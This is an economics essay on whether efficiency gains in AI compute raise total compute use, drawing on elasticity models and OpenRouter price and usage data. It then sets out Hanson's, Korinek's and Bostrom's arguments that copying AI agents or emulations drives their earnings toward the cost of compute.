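### When the supply of compute is limited

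The table assumes that anyone can rent more compute at the same price. Over a few weeks, the opposite assumption is closer to the truth, because the chips that exist are all anyone can use. If all of them stay busy, K cannot change. Halving c then doubles the number of tasks, whatever the elasticity is. The elasticity determines only what happens to the rent:

w varies as c^((1−ε)/ε)

With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers take twice as many tasks only if the price per task falls to a quarter. The efficiency gain halves the price, so the rent has to halve as well. With an elasticity of 1, the rent stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, buyers want more than twice as many tasks at half the price, and their competition for chips raises the rent to 1.26 times its old level.

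Owners switch chips off when the rent no longer covers electricity and upkeep, which sets a floor on the rent. Suppose those costs were 60 per cent of the old rent. In the case with an elasticity of 0.5, the rent would stop falling at that level, about 9 per cent of the chips would stand idle, and tasks would rise 1.83-fold instead of doubling.

Over several years, a higher rent leads manufacturers to build more chips. Let σ be the elasticity of supply, the percentage rise in compute supplied for each 1 per cent rise in the rent. Supply then varies as w^σ, and setting it equal to demand gives

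K varies as c^(σ(1−ε)/(ε+σ))

The next table shows the effects of halving c. Each cell gives the results for demand elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, in that order.

| Supply of compute | Rent | Compute used | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (σ = 0) | 0.5, 1, 1.26 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Somewhat responsive (σ = 1) | 0.79, 1, 1.15 | 0.79, 1, 1.15 | 1.59, 2, 2.30 |
| Unlimited at a constant rent | 1, 1, 1 | 0.71, 1, 1.41 | 1.41, 2, 2.83 |

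A more responsive supply makes the change in compute use larger but never reverses its direction. Gillingham and colleagues make a related point about oil. When drivers need less fuel, its price drops and other people buy more, but total use cannot rise above its original level, because only the fall in demand lowered the price. With a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1, they estimate that the price drop cancels about 30 per cent of the saving. The formula here gives ε/(ε + σ), or 29 per cent.

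More agents can therefore run on the same hardware without a Jevons paradox. With a fixed supply, compute use cannot rise, but the number of tasks doubles, and so does the number of agents if each one works at its old pace. The number of agents running rises by 41 per cent even when compute use falls by 29 per cent. A forecast of many more agents doesn't require elastic demand, as long as owners don't use the whole gain for longer thinking.

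### Whether demand for reasoning has a limit

Wiesner and colleagues argue that longer thinking can use up any efficiency gain. In their account, earlier waves of computing levelled off because markets matured and people had limited attention for things like video. Reasoning models are different because their answers improve when they compute for longer, and developers can train them further on problems and feedback that other models generate. They call the resulting demand "virtually unbounded". Even if hardware became 10 times as efficient and software 1,000 times, they expect that companies would use the gains for deeper reasoning and larger deployments.

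There is good evidence that agents can use enormous amounts of compute, such as the 10,000 that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. But a Jevons paradox also depends on how much the extra thinking is worth. Wiesner and colleagues describe performance as growing with exponential investments in compute, so that each equal improvement requires multiplying the compute again. Suppose the value of a result follows the same pattern, and q units of thinking are worth V × ln(q). This value has no saturation point. One more unit of thinking adds V/q, and the owner keeps buying until that equals the price p of a unit:

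V/q = p, so p × q = V

The owner spends the same amount on each task whatever the price. If an efficiency gain halves the price of thinking, the agent thinks for twice as long and uses as much compute as before, which is a rebound of 100 per cent but not backfire.

If thinking is instead worth V × √q, halving its price makes the owner buy four times as much, and compute use doubles. If the value levels off, as it does when an agent has almost certainly fixed a bug, compute use falls. So the absence of a saturation point isn't enough for Wiesner and colleagues to show that compute use will rise. They also need returns that diminish more slowly than a logarithm, or enough new tasks that become worth doing as the price falls. Either is plausible. A small improvement on a test can be worth a great deal if it makes an agent reliable enough to work alone. Even with logarithmic returns, any new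 tasks would increase total compute use.

The need for human review can limit how much cheaper compute raises demand. Suppose each task needs 1 dollar of compute and 4 dollars of an engineer's time to check the result, and demand has an elasticity of 2. Halving the compute per task lowers the full price only from 5 dollars to 4.50. People buy 23 per cent more tasks, and total compute use falls by 38 per cent despite the elastic demand. If compute became free, the number of tasks would still rise by only 56 per cent. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) discusses a cheap automated evaluator that the company TypeSafe named with Jevons in mind. The paper treats the total cost of a usable evaluation, including integration and review, as the relevant price. This limit will weaken wherever machines can do the checking. Nobody has to read every line of a computer-checked proof, but many business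 decisions have no such test.

Energy limits are harder to overcome. *Position* (2026) models a data centre's output as the smaller of two ceilings, one set by its chips and one by its power supply. Suppose the chips could produce 10 million tokens a second, but the power supply is enough for only 8 million. If new software halves the arithmetic per token but cuts the energy per token by only a fifth, the chips' ceiling rises to 20 million and the power ceiling to 10 million. Output then grows by a quarter, from 8 million to 10 million, instead of doubling. A government cap on the electricity used by all data centres, one of the policies Wiesner and colleagues discuss, would create a similar limit. Total energy use could not exceed the cap, but the number of tasks would still grow as each one needed less energy.

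Demand also can't stay elastic for very long at today's pace of improvement, because budgets are limited. With an elasticity of 1.5, a constant rent and a 13-fold efficiency gain every year, spending would grow 3.6-fold a year and be more than 600 times as high after five years. Spending on compute can take a growing share of GDP for some time, as Epoch AI expects, but it can't keep growing much faster than the economy indefinitely. Compute use can grow more than spending because cheaper chips let the same budget buy more.

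The supply of worthwhile tasks may be the most important limit. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that for a model of a given quality, demand for tokens falls along a straight line as the price rises. Even free tokens would then find only a limited number of uses. Apply the same assumption to a million possible tasks, worth anything from nothing to 1 dollar each, and let efficiency gains halve the price three times:

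| Price per task | Tasks bought | Compute used, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 200,000 | 1 |
| $0.40 | 600,000 | 1.5 |
| $0.20 | 800,000 | 1 |
| $0.10 | 900,000 | 0.56 |

The first gain raises compute use by half, and the next two reduce it to just over half its original level. Demand is elastic while most tasks are too expensive, and becomes inelastic once agents are doing most of them. A rise in compute use after one efficiency gain is therefore weak evidence of how the next will affect it.

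A better model can raise demand by doing things that customers would not have bought from the old one at any price. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, higher quality raises the most that anyone will pay for a token and shifts the whole demand line upwards. Compute use can then keep rising even if demand for each older kind of task levels off, much as Jevons expected new uses of coal to outweigh savings in any one industry. How long this can continue depends on how often new models make more kinds of work worth paying for.

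## What usage and price data show about demand for cheaper AI

If the compute rent stays constant, an efficiency gain raises total compute use only when the elasticity of demand is above 1. Economists have begun to estimate this elasticity from what developers pay for language models and how much they use them. Much of the data comes from OpenRouter, which publishes prices and daily token counts for hundreds of models. OpenRouter handles only about 1 per cent of the world's inference, according to *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026), and most of its customers are software developers, so its figures may not represent demand from banks, hospitals or people chatting with an app.

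### The same model from different sellers

Comparing prices and usage across models gives a misleading picture of how price affects demand, because better models cost more and also attract more users. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing companies that sell the same model. This is possible because anyone with enough chips can download an open model and sell access to it. More than 20 companies serve some of these models, often at very different prices.

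Their data set has 32,539 observations, each giving one seller's price and token count for one model on one day in 2025. When they compare all models and sellers on the same day, the elasticity is 0.55, which they consider too low because it ignores quality. Comparing only sellers of the same model raises it to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also allows for each seller's lasting advantages and daily changes in a model's popularity, is 1.11. The standard error is 0.22, so values from about 0.7 to 1.5 are plausible.

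Demirer and colleagues conclude that a short-run Jevons paradox is unlikely. An elasticity of 1.11 would be just enough for one if it applied to the whole market, but part of the response is customers switching between sellers. Suppose ten companies each sell 100 tokens of a model a day. One of them cuts its price by 10 per cent and sells 11 more tokens, 8 of them to customers who switch from the other nine. Total sales then rise by 3 tokens in 1,000, or 0.3 per cent, while the average price falls by about 1 per cent. The elasticity for the market is therefore only 0.3, although the seller faces an elasticity of 1.1.

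If developers compared prices every day, even a small price cut should win a seller most of the market, since the sellers offer the same product. An elasticity near 1 suggests that developers rarely change sellers, so it is weak evidence of what they would do after a year of lower prices. Some of the switching is automatic, because OpenRouter's software can choose a seller for them, partly by price. Demirer and colleagues accept that the long-run response could be larger, since firms take time to decide whether and how to use language models.

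Their case studies of new models give some support to a larger long-run response. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models. Total usage grew along with use of Flash, and its rivals had no clear loss. This fits the idea that cheap models bring in new work, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

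### Product lines and cloud computers

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University, also covers closed models. Closed models' prices hardly ever change after release, so there are almost no price changes to compare. Lisk therefore groups each company's models into flagship, balanced and value lines, whose average prices change as models enter and leave. The data cover 20 such lines over 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026.

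Lisk has to assume a size for the whole market because OpenRouter's data don't show how much its customers buy elsewhere. The estimated elasticity is 0.78 if the market is twice the usage seen on OpenRouter, and 1.10 if it is one and a half times that usage. The assumption hardly affects the finding that developers switch much less between open and closed models than within each group.

Both elasticities are for a single product line, so they still include switching between products. Lisk's coefficients also imply that if every product on the platform became 1 per cent cheaper, total usage would rise by only about 0.1 per cent (the price coefficient of 0.211 times the assumed outside share of 0.5). This figure deserves little weight because Lisk fixes the outside share at the same value every week, so the data can't show whether lower prices bring in new usage.

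Estimates for ordinary cloud computing are older and cover rented general-purpose machines. Hull and Sattath cite Jiang, Lee and Zomaya's estimate of an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013. More recently, Jin, Peng and Wang found average elasticities of 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of machines, and Brand and colleagues found about 0.5 in a market where customers could choose between standard and spot prices. These studies use different data and methods, so the lower recent figures are not good evidence that demand has become less elastic, though it may have as firms moved most of their worthwhile work to the cloud.

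OpenRouter's *State of AI*, which compares usage and cost across models, gives the lowest estimate. A 10 per cent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. Differences in quality between models can distort this comparison, a problem that Demirer and colleagues set out to avoid.

### A price cut of 90 per cent

A much larger price change came in summer 2026. On 9 July OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol (the most capable), Terra (the middle version) and Luna (the cheapest). OpenRouter offered Terra and Luna at half price from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its own prices, by 80 per cent for Luna and 20 per cent for Terra. With both discounts, OpenRouter customers paid 90 per cent less for Luna and 60 per cent less for Terra than at launch. Sol stayed at full price.

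OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily usage during the promotion with daily usage in the weeks before it. The last column below shows the logarithm of the change in usage divided by the logarithm of the change in price.

| Model | Price from 30 July, compared with launch | Daily tokens, compared with before | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% | 13.8 times | 1.14 |
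| Terra | 40% | 5.6 times | 1.88 |
| Sol | 100% | 1.11 times | – |

The full discounts did not apply for the first three days, and adjusting for this raises Luna's figure to about 1.2. Sol's small rise suggests that general interest in the new models caused little of the growth in Luna and Terra.

However, much of the response was switching. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on the platform rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent, and OpenRouter attributes about three quarters of that gain to share lost by other companies. Usage of most other companies' models still rose, so a loss of share did not always mean a loss of tokens.

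The same data allow a rough check on whether customers used more AI in total. OpenAI's share of tokens rose from 7.1 to 12.4 per cent while its token volume nearly doubled, so total volume on the platform grew by at most about 15 per cent (2 × 7.1 ÷ 12.4 = 1.15). It was already growing at about that pace. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) estimates that total volume had nearly tripled since March, or grown roughly 15 per cent every 19 days, the length of the promotion. The response to the discounts is good evidence that developers move quickly to a cheap model, but it shows no clear increase in total usage. The discounts could still have increased usage modestly, since growth might have slowed in August without them.

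When OpenRouter's discount ended, the prices of Luna and Terra doubled, though both stayed below their launch prices. Over the next six days, customers used 38 per cent more Luna and Terra tokens a day than during the promotion. Only about 32 per cent of the more than 100,000 customers who had tried the models were still using them, so those who remained must have been unusually heavy users. Total usage probably rose because it was still building up during the promotion and the largest customers stayed after moving their work over. Comparing usage over such short periods can therefore give a misleading picture of how price affects demand.

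Prices can also fall for reasons other than efficiency. OpenAI said that more efficient serving made the lower prices possible, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also points to pressure from cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* reports that better low-level chip code helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20 per cent. If that were the whole saving, 13.8 times as many Luna tokens would take about 11 times as much compute, and most of the price cut would have come out of OpenAI's profit margin. Such a cut can raise compute use without a Jevons paradox, because the compute needed for each task has hardly changed.

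### Spending and the shift to agents

Over longer periods, prices have fallen while spending has risen. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, reports that token prices had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action". Analysts at the consultancy Bain found that token costs halved from December 2024 to December 2025 while the number of tokens grew by 450 per cent, which together would raise spending 2.75-fold.

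Agents account for much of the recent growth. According to Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of data, people last used more tokens than agents on 6 February 2026. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* reports that by 10 August agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens a week and people 1.4 trillion. Agents' use had grown 14-fold in six months and people's 2.8-fold. OpenRouter distinguishes agents from people by combining seven behavioural signals, using weights it hasn't published. One program, Hermes Agent, used about a fifth of the agents' tokens.

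Agents use about five times as many tokens as people, but less than five times as much compute. About 70 per cent of agents' tokens are rereads of earlier text, which take little compute because the provider has stored the results. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* (2026) gives a share above 85 per cent on a different measure. If rereads cost a tenth of the normal price and make up 70 per cent of agents' tokens, agents' bill is only about twice people's. Some of the remaining tokens are wasted, for example when an agent keeps repeating a failed step.

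### Why growth rates don't reveal the elasticity

A simple calculation from Bain's figures gives an elasticity of about 2.5, since tokens grew 5.5-fold while the price halved. But this assumes that nothing except the price changed. In the demand formula T = A(wc)^(−ε), the overall size of demand, A, can grow as well, and many combinations of A and ε fit the same figures:

| Elasticity | Growth in tokens due to the lower price | Growth in tokens due to everything else |
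|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 1 | 2-fold | 2.75-fold |
| 1.5 | 2.8-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 2.5 | 5.5-fold | none |

Several changes in 2025 would have increased usage even if prices had stayed the same. Models became good enough to work as agents, more firms tried them, and each request used more tokens. Bain's analysts attribute much of the growth in demand to companies upgrading to better models and asking more of them.

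The price is hard to define too. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid in 2025 stayed near $1 per million input tokens and ranged between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, because customers kept moving to better models. The average price therefore changed too little to give a reliable elasticity, while the 1,000-fold fall applies to models that most customers had stopped using.

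Some of the growth under "everything else" may also be a delayed effect of efficiency. A firm might build an agent in 2026 only because tokens became cheap in 2025. That growth belongs in the long-run elasticity, but if a better model were released at the same time, the growth would look like a result of quality. The trends are therefore consistent with a long-run Jevons paradox but do not establish one.

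To separate these causes, a platform could run an experiment in which it gives a random half of its customers the same percentage discount on every model for a year, then compares the two groups' total usage. Both groups would have access to the same new models, and a discount on everything would give customers little reason to switch between them. The platform would still have to check that customers with the discount weren't just moving work from elsewhere.

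### Whether compute is scarce

In 2026 there were signs of a shortage of compute for the most capable models, especially at busy times, but much weaker signs of one for small models. Part of the evidence for a general shortage is Epoch AI's comparison of demand with supply in May 2026. The number of tokens processed had grown about 10-fold a year, both at Google and, according to an estimate by the research firm Exponential View, across all providers. The capacity of the world's chips to run a fixed model had grown only 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI concluded that a "compute crunch" was probably near, if it hadn't already begun.

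These measures of demand record use, which is limited by how many tokens chips can produce. At those rates, the average token must take about a third as much capacity each year as the year before, unless providers are also filling idle chips or moving chips from training to inference. Smaller models and rereads that take little computation could explain much of this decline. The comparison shows that providers have turned efficiency gains into many more tokens, but it doesn't show how many more tokens customers would have bought at the same price.

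Epoch AI also estimated potential demand from software engineers. If every engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could easily have met this demand if inputs were short. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, which long coding sessions can reach, the chips could have supplied only an eighth of the upper estimate. A shortage is therefore most likely to affect agents that carry long records in their inputs.

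The rent for a given type of chip would be a more direct sign of scarcity. New chips normally make older ones less valuable, so a steady or rising rent for an old chip would mean demand is keeping up with both new supply and better software. *There's not enough AI* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying "cloud GPUs are sold out". If so, some customers would have rented more at the posted price, and that price understates what a chip is worth to them. Huang has an interest in making chips sound scarce because he sells them, but his statement fits Amazon's report of striking demand already in place for 2028.

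Prices for the most capable models have risen. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus 5, and Google's flagship went from $1.50 to $12 over four generations, according to Tunguz. Epoch AI had predicted higher prices for the best models as compute became scarce. But a newer flagship is a better product and may take more compute to run, so a higher price per token doesn't prove that economic rent has risen.

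Prices for less capable models moved the other way. After its 80 per cent cut, Luna cost 1.20 dollars per million output tokens, about a fortieth of the price of Fable 5. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI also cut Sol's prices, by 20 per cent for input and a third for output, until at least 21 November. A company with no spare chips would have little reason to encourage much more use, so the cuts suggest that OpenAI had spare capacity or could make room for more users. It may also have accepted lower profits to keep customers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that rising bills were leading companies to limit their use and look for cheaper models.

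Usage quotas are better evidence of a physical shortage, because a provider that limits paying customers is turning away demand. Epoch AI notes that by May 2026 Anthropic had reduced its quotas during peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. Anthropic was evidently short of compute at the busiest hours and had some to spare at others. An agent that can wait until night may therefore get compute when one that must answer immediately can't.

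Some customers limit their own use of AI because they decide that the extra work isn't worth the price, even though they could obtain more compute. Rogelberg reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in the first four months of 2026 and then capped spending at 1,500 dollars a month per employee. In a KPMG survey cited by PPC Land, 49 per cent of business leaders had scaled back their use of agents when the running costs exceeded the value.

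## The argument that copying drives agents' earnings down to the cost of compute

Whenever an agent's work sells for more than the agent costs to run, somebody can profit by running another copy. Each extra copy adds to the supply of that kind of work and lowers its price. If nothing interrupts this, copying continues until an agent earns barely enough to pay for its compute. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) about uploads, which are software copies of particular human minds. To make one, engineers would scan a person's brain, model each small part of it and run the model on a computer, much as programmers can move an old program to a new machine without understanding how it works.

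### A lawyer who accepts copies

Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who has become an upload and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, while the copy would start with only her skills. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which requires a wage that covers some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

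Suppose contract lawyers earn $100 an hour, and this lawyer thinks life is worth living at $10 an hour, loan repayments included. A copy is then worth making at any wage above $10, so she and her copies keep accepting offers until the wage is close to $10. Lawyers who need more than that leave the trade. There are now more contract lawyers than before, and a large share of them are copies of one person.

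The argument rests on five premises:

- A copy can start work at once, without a childhood or years of training.
- Lenders or investors will finance copies in return for part of their future earnings.
- At least a few capable minds will accept copying at low pay.
- Factories can build the hardware quickly.
- Nobody stops the copying.

For the third premise, Hanson needs only enough people willing to be copied for low wages that they can't conspire to keep wages high. Most people might refuse to be copied for $10 an hour, but their refusal wouldn't keep wages up, because the few who accept can supply as many workers as the market will take.

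Hanson describes two points at which wages could stop falling. Copying might reach a limit of values, where no capable upload thinks copies are worth making at the going wage. Or it might reach subsistence, where a lower standard of living would reduce a copy's productivity so much that it couldn't afford even that standard. Hanson expected the limit of values not to last, since the minds most willing to be copied would make up a growing share of the population. The end state is a Malthusian equilibrium, in which a population has grown until its marginal member earns only enough to cover its upkeep, which for an upload is mostly compute.

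Today's agents fit the first premise at least as well as uploads would, since McKenzie's Grimm adds a working copy within seconds. The third premise hardly matters for them, because a language-model agent doesn't require a minimum wage. Its owner decides whether to copy it by comparing the price of its work with the cost of running it, so its "earnings" are what the owner receives for an hour of its work. The doubtful premises are the ones about hardware and about nobody stopping the copying.

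### The wage formula

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a more exact account of where wages would settle. He called the uploads "ems", short for brain emulations. As a formula for one hour of work, his account is

earnings = w × c + F ÷ (N × H) + x

Here w is the compute rent and c is the compute one copy uses, so the first term is the hourly cost of hardware. F is the cost of training one mind for the job, N is the number of copies made from it, and H is the number of hours each copy works. The last term, x, is the extra pay needed to get two productive minds to compete for the same kind of job.

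Let hardware cost $2 an hour, let training cost $1 million, and let each copy work 2,000 hours. Leaving out x gives these results:

| Copies sharing the training | Training cost per hour | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $502 |
| 100 | $5 | $7 |
| 10,000 | $0.05 | $2.05 |

With 10,000 copies, the cost of training hardly matters, and earnings are within 3 per cent of the cost of hardware. A specialism with work for only 100 copies still pays three and a half times the cost of hardware. The argument therefore applies best to large markets in which one worker is as good as another.

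The extra pay, x, is harder to estimate. A mind that is the only one able to do a job can charge as much as customers will pay, and a potential rival will train for the job only if it expects to earn something once the two compete. In *The Age of Em*, his book on an economy of emulations, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. This estimate rests on his judgement about how many competitors are enough to push wages down that far. Only a few companies make the most capable AI models, so x could be large for work that only those models can do.

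Rest also adds to the cost. If hardware costs $2 an hour, a copy that works for eight hours and rests for 16 on the same hardware has to earn $6 for each working hour. Hanson therefore expects copies that exist only for a short task to do most of the work. Coding agents that shut down after fixing a bug already work this way.

If engineers halve the compute each copy needs, and hardware is plentiful and its rent stays the same, each copy's hardware cost falls from $2 to $1 an hour. With 10,000 copies, earnings fall from $2.05 to $1.05. Customers get the saving, because any owner who still charges $2.05 loses work to one who charges less. The copies earn no less than before relative to their hardware cost.

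### Who collects the compute rent

When the supply of hardware is fixed, the profit goes to the owners of the hardware. Suppose every chip is busy, an hour of an agent's work sells for $10, and the chip-hour it uses costs $2 to provide. Anyone with a copy that could earn $10 will pay almost $10 to rent a chip, so competition between copies raises the rent to about that level. As before, the copy has almost nothing left after paying for its compute, but now the chip's owner makes about $8 an hour.

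"The cost of compute" can therefore mean either the rent or the cost of providing the hardware. Copying alone drives an agent's earnings down only to the rent. The rent falls to the cost of providing hardware only if somebody builds more of it.

If engineers halve the compute per copy while the number of chips stays fixed, each chip runs two agents. The fixed-supply formula from the discussion of the Jevons paradox then gives the new prices:

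| Elasticity of demand | Price of an agent-hour | Rent for a chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| 1 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 1.5 | $6.30 | $12.60 |

Customers pay less per hour of work in every row. The chip's owner gains from greater efficiency only if demand is elastic, but collects everything above the $2 cost in all three cases.

A similar result holds for people. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which compute can do all economically valuable work. Human wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work, which is what that compute could earn in its best other use. If the compute that could replace an accountant for an hour would earn $100 in fusion research, nobody gains by replacing an accountant who charges $90. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's conclusion that average wages would be higher than today if compute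 and human skill were the only scarce resources. Labour's share of total income would still approach zero as the stock of compute grew.

Hanson, by contrast, expects wages to make up a growing share of income in an economy of emulations. Much of this disagreement seems to come from classifying the same income differently. If an emulation earns $2.05 and pays $2 of it to rent hardware, Hanson can count the full $2.05 as a wage, whereas in Restrepo's model the $2 is income from compute.

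### Falling wages in a growing economy

Low earnings per copy are compatible with very fast growth, as Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, shows with a modified version of a standard growth model. Total output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, K is ordinary capital such as factories, and M is ordinary computers. Labour includes both human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them.

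An investor will buy a computer to do a person's job only if its output covers the interest on its price plus the value it loses as newer computers get cheaper. At first computers are too expensive for this, so people do all the labour and their wages rise with output per person. Ordinary computers help raise wages by making human work more productive. Once computers become worth buying as workers, a person can earn no more than the computer that could do the same job, and wages then fall as fast as computer prices.

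The growth rate of output in this model is

(growth of A + a × growth of human population + m × rate of fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − β − m)

where a is the share of output that depends on human labour and m is the share that depends on computers. Hanson lets technology improve by 1 per cent a year, the human population grow by 1.5 per cent and computer prices halve every two years, with β = 0.5. Before machine workers arrive, a is 0.25 and m is 0.02, so output grows by 4.3 per cent a year. Afterwards the human share moves over to computers, which makes a zero and m 0.27, and growth jumps to 45 per cent.

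On Hanson's figures, output grows about 1.6-fold a year, but the combined number of human and machine workers grows 2.2-fold, so output per worker falls by 29 per cent a year. People can still become much richer if they keep a constant share of the capital, including the machine workers or the debts those workers owe.

The argument depends heavily on the assumptions that investors can turn output into new computers instantly and that computer prices keep falling at a steady rate regardless of demand. A shortage of chips would break both assumptions and move income to the chips' owners, as in the fixed-supply example. The fall in human wages also depends on people having no special demand for human service. If customers spend enough on being served by a person to keep the human share at 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise with total output, though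 this demand does not protect machine workers' wages.

### Two populations that need resources

The economist Anton Korinek gives humans and machines the same role in an economic model. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018), both populations supply labour, absorb resources to maintain themselves, and grow or shrink according to how much they absorb. People absorb food and housing, while machines absorb electricity and new parts. Some resource, such as land or energy, is in fixed supply. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) uses the term "absorption frontier" for the set of all combinations of humans and machines that the economy can sustain.

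A small example shows what the frontier looks like. Let land receive half of all output. Let each person and each machine need one unit of output to survive, and let a machine do four times as much work as a person. With one unit of land, Korinek's production function becomes

output = √(humans + 4 × machines)

In a steady state, this has to equal the number of humans plus the number of machines. Some of the possible combinations, in any unit of population, are these:

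| Humans | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.08 | 3.58 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |

The first two rows show why people would want machines. Each machine produces more than its own upkeep, so the economy can support a third more people than it could without machines. After that the two populations compete, and adding machines reduces the number of humans, although total output keeps rising and is highest when no humans are left. Korinek uses cases like the last row to argue that an economy doesn't need people to provide demand, because machines can produce entirely for other machines.

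Who owns the land determines where on the frontier the economy ends up. In the second row, people own all of it. Each machine earns exactly its upkeep, a state Korinek describes as "emancipated but broke". Each person earns only a quarter of a unit by working and gets the other three quarters from land rent. If machines, or whoever acts for them, acquire part of the land, its rent supports more machines and fewer people.

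Korinek then assumes that machines become steadily more productive. The human population and the value of human work both shrink towards zero unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that humans keep all the property, so that the economy stays at the combination that supports the most people. The second is that the fixed resources needed for human goods have no value to machines. The third is that human labour is essential to something machines need.

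The model is Malthusian because it has a fixed resource. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, considers an economy with no such bottleneck, which can produce more of both its capital and its machines. Human labour still loses its scarcity, as in Hanson's growth model, but output can grow without limit. For AI agents, compute is fixed over a few weeks, and energy may be the harder limit over decades.

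### Bostrom on the return of Malthus

Malthus's prediction failed for two centuries because economies grew faster than populations. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) argues that this happened because people reproduce slowly and many want fewer children than they could support. Uploads and AI systems could remove both limits. A copy has no childhood, so a population of uploads might double within days, and no economy could keep up with that for long. A welfare programme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and allowed unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt.

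Bostrom returned to the problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the outcome depends on who pays for new minds. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a summary written for a reading group, Bostrom expects the number of minds to grow until resources run short if each new mind draws support from a common pool. Parents can avoid this by supporting their offspring from their own wealth. Suppose two people each receive $1,000 a year from investments, and one of them makes nine copies. With a common pool, 11 people share $2,000 and get about $182 each. If each family supports its own members, the original and the nine copies get $100 each, while the other person still has $1,000.

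Family responsibility protects only income from property. The copies still compete for work, so the second person's wage falls no matter who pays for the copies. Bostrom also says a group can be outcompeted in two ways. It may lose its resources and die out, or it may keep its numbers and wealth but become an ever smaller part of a growing world.

An agent that earns only its upkeep need not have a miserable life. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects poor emulations to work most of the time but live in comfortable virtual surroundings, without hunger, sickness or pain. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against judging such a life by imagining oneself in it. *Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group, lists reasons why emulations might be content, including that people who enjoy work are likely to be chosen for emulation, but leaves the question open.

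### Owners and families that stop copying early

A profit-seeking owner has a reason to stop copying before earnings reach the cost of compute, because each new copy lowers the price that all the others can charge. Suppose the first agent-hour in some market is worth $12, the price falls by $1 for every 1,000 copies at work, and each copy costs $2 an hour to run. If each owner chooses how many copies to run, taking the others' numbers as given, the results are as follows:

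| Owners | Copies at work | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | $7.00 |
| 2 | 6,667 | $5.33 |
| 10 | 9,091 | $2.91 |
| Anyone may copy | 10,000 | $2.00 |

Hanson foresaw this in 1994. He expected some families of uploads to decide centrally how many copies to make, so that they could charge enough to recover the cost of training, as software companies do. But a family can limit only its own copying, and when it makes fewer copies, copying becomes more profitable for its rivals.

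AI markets contain examples near both ends of the table. A few companies control the most capable models and can keep prices above cost. Many companies sell the same open models, but Demirer and colleagues found that these companies charge different prices, which suggests that competition doesn't bring every price down to cost.

### Which minds get copied

In a critique of *The Age of Em* for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan doubts that emulations would resemble ordinary people. He asks why employers, who could choose whom to copy, wouldn't choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". He also asks why owners wouldn't threaten emulations with pain to make them work harder, as slave-labour systems have done.

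Hanson replied in the comments that control isn't always easy, and pointed to how little control shareholders have over public companies. He had told io9 that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence, since an owner has to pay for the hardware anyway. The profit argument is less convincing when threats raise a worker's output.

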